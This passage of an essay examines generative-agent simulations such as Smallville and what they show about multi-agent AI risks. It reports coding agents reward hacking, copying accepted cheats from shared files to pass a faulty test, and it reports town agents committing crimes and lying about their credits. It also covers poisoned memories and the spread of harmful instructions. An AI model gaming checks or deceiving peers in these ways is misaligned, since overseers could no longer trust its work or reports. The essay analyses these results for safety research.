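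A pattern can persist after researchers remove the hint that seemed to explain it, but this does not show where the pattern came from. Popular agents might attract friends because they are already well connected, or because the researchers gave them more likeable personalities.

### Does recognising a game explain its result?

A 2025 dispute concerns the same question. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents from a larger population each chose a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and no agent could see the whole population. Even so, the population settled on one shared name. In some cases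 it favoured a particular name even though agents with no history had shown no preference for it.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that this could be *data leakage*, in which a model reproduces a result from its training data instead of generating it through interaction. The naming game is well known in research on conventions. Barrie and Törnberg reported that the models recognised the game's structure and could recall its outcome, and concluded that the behaviour was indistinguishable from memorisation. Ashery and co-authors replied that contamination is a real concern but does not rule out the study of emergence in such populations. They pointed to self-organisation in their experiments and to dynamics that differed between models.

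Both sides have a point. Recognition is a serious problem for the claim that language models converge on a convention without being told to, because training data that describes the game also describes players ending up in agreement. But an agent can't use that to predict which name the others will choose. A preference built into every copy of the model could lead them to the same name, so it matters that the population sometimes favoured a name that single agents did not. Memory of the scientific literature explains that finding much less well than it explains convergence.

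### Emergent does not mean realistic

Even if the interaction produced everything that happened in Smallville, real people might behave differently. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed simulations with language-model agents and found that many rely on *face validity*, meaning that the results look plausible to an observer. Believability, which the 100 judges rated in 2023, is a measure of face validity. Language models make face validity easy because they write fluent and sensible text, but they tend to exaggerate the stereotypes of the groups they imitate.

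Schelling's model shows that a simulation can produce emergent behaviour without being realistic. Its segregation is emergent by any reasonable standard, but Larooij and Törnberg note that the model makes segregation look like a natural result of individual preferences. It leaves out structural racism and red-lining, the practice of denying loans to residents of Black neighbourhoods. In general, a simulation of this type can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is the actual cause, since several mechanisms may produce the same pattern.

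In Schelling's model, at least, anyone can see what each rule does. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can say exactly why it had an agent accept an invitation. Larooij and Törnberg therefore think generative simulations lack both the simplicity of formal models and the empirical support of data-driven ones.

How much this matters for Smallville depends on the claim. Zhou and colleagues exempt from their six conditions studies that examine only what a group of machines does and make no claim about people. The memory streams are the right evidence for the claim that 25 agents spread news and gathered at a café. Claiming that a real town would respond to an invitation in the same way would require comparing the simulation with real towns.

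In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and a larger team tested agents against data from real people. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave a language model each transcript so that it could answer as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents matched the interviewees' answers 85% as accurately as the interviewees matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a much harder test than believability, because an agent could fail it by giving a convincing answer that the interviewee would not give.

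But the agents in the study answered questions separately instead of living together in a town, so it did not examine whether they would pass on news or turn up to a party as the 1,052 people they were modelled on would. Small errors in each agent could also add up in a group. If every agent is slightly more likely than the person it is modelled on to repeat a piece of news, the difference grows with each retelling.

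## What does Smallville say about the risks of many interacting AI agents?

In 2023, Park's team worried mostly about how generative agents might affect their users. *Generative Agents* names four ethical risks. Users may become attached to an agent, so the team wanted agents to disclose that they are programs and not to return confessions of love. An agent may misjudge what a user wants, which matters little in a game but could do harm elsewhere. People could use agents for deepfakes, misinformation and tailored persuasion, so the team proposed that platforms log agents' inputs and outputs. The team also suggested that the year needed to build such a system might deter some misusers, although it published its code. The fourth risk is that designers consult simulated people instead of real ones.

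Elsewhere in the paper, the team mentions that a carefully worded conversation might convince an agent of an event that never happened. This comes closest to a risk for the whole group, because an agent that stores a false story can repeat it to others. But the team discusses only the deceived agent and doesn't list a failure of the whole town among the risks.

### From a party to a safety argument

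Other researchers have since used results like Smallville's to argue that groups of agents can do things that nobody told any agent to do. Safety tests mostly examine one agent at a time, so they can miss failures that arise only in groups. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites generative agents that coordinate events and spread information, and argues for studying safety at the level of interactions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that today's systems are "developed and tested in isolation". *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes safety in multi-agent simulations as largely unexplored.

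Smallville supports only the premise about what groups of agents can do, and only weakly. The researchers didn't tell the guests to attend Isabella's party, but they did give her the idea for it, and they ran the simulation only once. The experiment provides no evidence about how companies test their models.

The argument also depends on tests of single agents failing to predict what the group does, which neither premise establishes. Park's team interviewed agents one at a time and watched the town, but never tried to predict the town's behaviour from the interviews. Some of that behaviour would have been easy to predict. For example, if an agent rarely turns down a suggestion in one conversation, there will probably be few refusals in a town of 25 such agents.

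### Which group failures did the town display?

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three types according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. They also identify seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The table lists the three types and the three factors that are easiest to compare with Smallville.

| Category | Meaning | Closest event in Smallville |
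|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to act together | Four agents liked the idea of the party but made no plan to go |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss an outcome that would help some and hurt none | None reported |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they shouldn't, at the expense of others | None reported |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents lack information that others have | About half the town never heard of the party |
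| Network effects | Errors spread, or many agents fail alike because they share a model | John left out Eddy's deadline when he passed on the news; agents were generally too agreeable |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | None; the party was Isabella's goal |

Even miscoordination is only a loose match, because Hammond and colleagues require the agents to have identical preferences, and four polite expressions of interest are weak evidence of that. Hammond and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that they knew of no example of emergent agency among agents powered by language models.

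Three of the other factors (selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and problems of commitment) had no clear counterpart in Smallville's two quiet days. The last, multi-agent security, covers planted memories, which Park's team mentioned but didn't test. Hammond and colleagues describe a later experiment by Gu and co-authors in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if each affected agent passed the image to one new agent per step, the number affected would double each time and reach a million in about twenty steps.

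Two small experiments in the same report come closer to supporting the safety argument. In one, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Although each copy would pass a test on its own country's rules, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

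The other experiment resembles the way news travelled in Smallville. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite the researchers checked how many factual questions could still be answered from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss was roughly 6% per step, which might look tolerable in a test of only one rewrite. The styles, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers, probably made the model more likely to drop facts, so a plain retelling might lose fewer.

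### How cheating spreads among coding agents

*Agentic Microphysics* points out that naming a risk in a taxonomy does not show which rules of interaction or mixtures of agents produce it. To find out, researchers have to change one condition at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

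Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent either submitted correct code or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

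When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file. The file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This contrast probably exaggerates the influence of teammates, because the teams produced these cheats themselves, and a problem that led one member to cheat was likely to lead others to cheat too. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by planting the file and varying only the number of accepted cheats in it. With one accepted cheat in the file instead of none, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. For gpt-4.1 it went up from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra moved less, from 17% to 58%. These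 effects are still very large, but they don't hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Among team members who saw no cheat, 44% still cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and were not given it. So a prompt started much of the cheating, and the shared file spread it. Prompts steer many social simulations in a similar way.

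Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated anyway. They may have been copying a method that worked, even though the reviewer had rejected it. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

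Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no label marked any code as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, no agent cheated in any round, so whether a cheat spreads can depend on the task.

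In these networks, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour, as the party invitation had spread between agents who met. In the smaller teams, one entry in a shared file was available to the whole team at once, with no retelling to distort it. To show that an agent had heard about the party from another agent, it was enough to find the conversation in its memory. But a coding agent can invent a cheat by itself, so Vaid needed comparison groups to distinguish copying from invention. In one of them, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had no cheat to copy.

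These experiments fill a gap that Smallville leaves in the safety argument, because they show that testing a model alone poorly predicted how it behaved among teammates. But testing for this problem may not require simulating a society. Most of the agents that copied a cheat were responding to a file that Vaid had written in advance, so a tester could show the same file to a single agent. The file doesn't have to come from a teammate. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the file named a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when the file presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt.

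### Five towns with different models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town, and only the language model differed. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for voting, punching, stealing and arson, though the rules prohibited the crimes. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could also die by a vote of the others. The figures below come from the company's own report and the accompanying paper.

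| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

Emergence AI ran each set-up "several times", without saying how many, and reports that the general outcome was the same each time. Repeated runs are better evidence than a single run, but Emergence AI published figures from only one run per town, so readers can't check how much the numbers varied. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, which does not match the report's 352 crimes.

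The towns differed dramatically, but this doesn't show that groups fail in ways single agents would not, because nobody tested the same agents alone in the same world. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive, and a test with one agent might well have revealed that.

The mixed town is more relevant because it shows the same models among different neighbours. The company emphasises that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft there. But the paper reports only three violations in 8,168 actions by two agents, which is very little evidence. The Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction. Their violations fell from 4.6% of their actions among other Grok agents to 0.4% in the mixed town. If this holds up in more runs, neighbours can improve an agent's behaviour as well as worsen it. Akkil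 and colleagues present these results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

Crime counts also miss failures such as deception. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's records showed that it had some. Its agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, much like the agreeable agents of Smallville.

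### A live network with little social life

Moltbook, a social network on which all the participants are AI agents, gives them much less encouragement to be social than simulated towns do. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. The site had communities, votes and followers, but 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Just 2.1% of agents ever posted in a community that matched their profile.

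Much of the activity on Moltbook came from an instruction file that agents fetched from its server, by default every 30 minutes. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the operators made it a step in the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast this with Smallville, whose designers gave the agents goals, memories and a social setting. Moltbook's agents had no memory between sessions. The comparison suggests that agents don't form a community just because there are many of them and they can write to each other.

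Such a network can still be harmful. The researchers found leaked access keys, login tokens and instructions for cyberattacks, which stayed online because agents rarely used the votes that might have buried them. The shared instruction file is a separate risk, because a bad edit to it could reach a large share of the agents within an hour, even if they never spoke to one another.

### Do townspeople tell us anything about workers?

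The main objection to drawing safety lessons from Smallville is that its agents had a different task from the agents people now deploy. The model behind Isabella was supposed to write what a friendly café worker would plausibly do, so forgetting a guest when planning her Valentine's party may even make her more believable. A coding agent is supposed to produce working code, and its typical shortcuts, such as exploiting a flawed test, have no equivalent in planning a party.

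Smallville's agents and agents at work both pass on text that other agents store and act on. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, also puts them in the same class, agents that interact with each other, which it separates from agents that assist human users. Isabella invented an announcement by Sam only in an interview, but if she had mentioned it to a neighbour, nothing in the neighbour's memory stream would have marked it as false. The same can happen among agents at work. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which a group of agents pursues goals such as opening online shops. The agents regularly condense their memories, which can remove the caveats from a doubtful conclusion. Kozobarich warns that other agents can then pick up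 an invented detail, document it and base decisions on it. This spread is limited because the Village's agents also write guides and histories that no other agent reads.

The reply holds for the route by which errors travel, but not for how often they travel or what agents do once an error arrives, because those depend on the model, the instructions and the task. Groups of agents that do tasks are better evidence on those questions. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports conformity and collusion-like coordination in groups that competed for resources, handed work down a chain or made joint decisions, though nobody had instructed them to behave that way. Researchers would have to plant a false report among coding agents to find out how far it would spread, as Vaid did with a cheat.
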